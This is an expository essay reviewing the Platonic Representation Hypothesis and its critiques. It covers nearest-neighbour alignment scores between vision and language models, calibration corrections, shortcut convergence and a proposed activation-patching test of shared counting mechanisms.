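Two models may have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare their representations unit by unit. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each model represents as similar. For input $i$, let $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in models $A$ and $B$. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that they have in common:

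$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received the pictures and the language models received the captions. The score was the average share of each item's $k = 10$ nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

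"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. And if several solutions fit equally well, a bias towards simple ones should lead different models to the same solution.

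Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which some models would converge exactly. These models learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. The similarity they assign to observations $a$ and $b$ then approaches, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. If pictures and text each recorded every event completely, both would have the same co-occurrence statistics, and so the same $K$. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions increased alignment. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but sees no good reason to think that they are converging on a deeper reality.

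### What survives closer measurement

Some of the reported convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several similarity scores rise when representations have more units, even for unrelated representations. Studies also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance than with models that have fewer layers.

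Their correction is to shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recompute the score. If only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed a threshold $\tau$, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40 into 0.25. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

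*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are the closest 1%, and may not be very similar to it. When the set grew to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used pictures or both used text still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable if $k$, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the set so that it always covered the closest 1%.

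A vision model might place a photograph of a car nearest to one of another car at the same angle, while a language model places the photograph's caption nearest to a caption about the same make of car. Neither grouping is wrong, so low agreement between picture and text representations is weak evidence that either model is disorganised.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. Alignment levelled off when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, but the trend partly continued when they used tests closer to text prediction. Longer captions increased alignment, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

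Convergence among language models looks stronger. Given detailed descriptions of pictures, six models ordered the pictures within a category very similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. *Beyond Language* (2026) also found similar structure in GPT-2 and Llama, though with only 324 inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the convergence, because a representation also depends on the data.

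### Where the two hypotheses conflict

A network with fractured representations can still align closely with another network. The two skull networks produce identical images, so their output layers agree on every pixel's neighbours. A study that included the output layers and reported only the best-matching pair of layers would give the two networks a perfect alignment score.

Comparing earlier layers could reveal the difference. In the small example, the unified network's hidden unit is 0.4 at both $x = 0.4$ and $x = -0.4$. The fractured network's two hidden units are (0.4, 0) at the first point and (0, 0.4) at the second, so it represents the matching points differently. But if a later layer adds the two numbers, both points become 0.4, as in the unified network. Alignment at one layer is therefore poor evidence about how a network computed its representation.

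Models can also converge on a shortcut. Suppose 10% of photographs contain a cow, 20% contain grass and 9.5% contain both. If we count things in the same photograph as occurring together, the formula for $K$ gives $\log(0.095/0.02) \approx 1.56$ for cow and grass. Two models that learned these statistics perfectly would both represent cows and grass as closely related, and both might fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations.

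Simplicity bias, one of the three reasons for convergence, is also a reason to expect shared shortcuts. Training on more tasks makes shared shortcuts less likely if some of the tasks break the correlation the shortcuts rely on. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that have to do many things well, and accept that specialised systems may use shortcuts.

Researchers disagree mainly about what happens to representations as models and datasets grow. Huh and colleagues expect more tasks and data to leave only good representations. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this will happen at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that both could be right, with unified representations for well-covered topics and fractured ones elsewhere. As evidence of unified representations, they cite orderly structures that other researchers have found in language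 models for counting, colours and days of the week. As evidence of fractured ones, they cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that didn't affect the meaning.

### A test for large models

An orderly representation of number in one context doesn't show that the model uses it in others. A better test would use a model that counts both bricks and apples correctly. Researchers could copy activity from a prompt about seven bricks into one about four bricks, and look for components that change the answer to seven. They could then copy the same components' activity from the seven-brick prompt into a prompt about four apples, and see whether the answer again changes to seven.

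If the answer becomes "seven apples", the two tasks share a representation of number. If it stays at four, the model probably represents the number of apples elsewhere. If it becomes "seven bricks", the components also carry the kind of object, which suggests that number and kind are entangled.

Two separate counting mechanisms might still write their results to the same place, so the researchers would also need to disable the components that compute the number of bricks and see whether counting apples suffers equally. Some differences would be consistent with a single mechanism, since the model has to recognise different words. Comparing two differently worded prompts about bricks would show how much overlap to expect from a single mechanism. Backup mechanisms could hide the damage, so the researchers would need to disable components in combination as well as one at a time.

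Repeating this with models of increasing ability, on both common and rare topics, would test the two predictions. If alignment and shared mechanisms increase together, agreement between models is a useful sign of better organisation. If alignment increases but the mechanisms remain separate, Kumar and colleagues' worry applies even to models that answer every question correctly.

A test for shared shortcuts needs inputs that break the usual correlations, such as an image of a cow on a beach. Capable vision models could have equally high alignment scores whether they all represent this image as most similar to images of other cows, which means they have converged on the animal, or to images of empty beaches, which means they have converged on the background.
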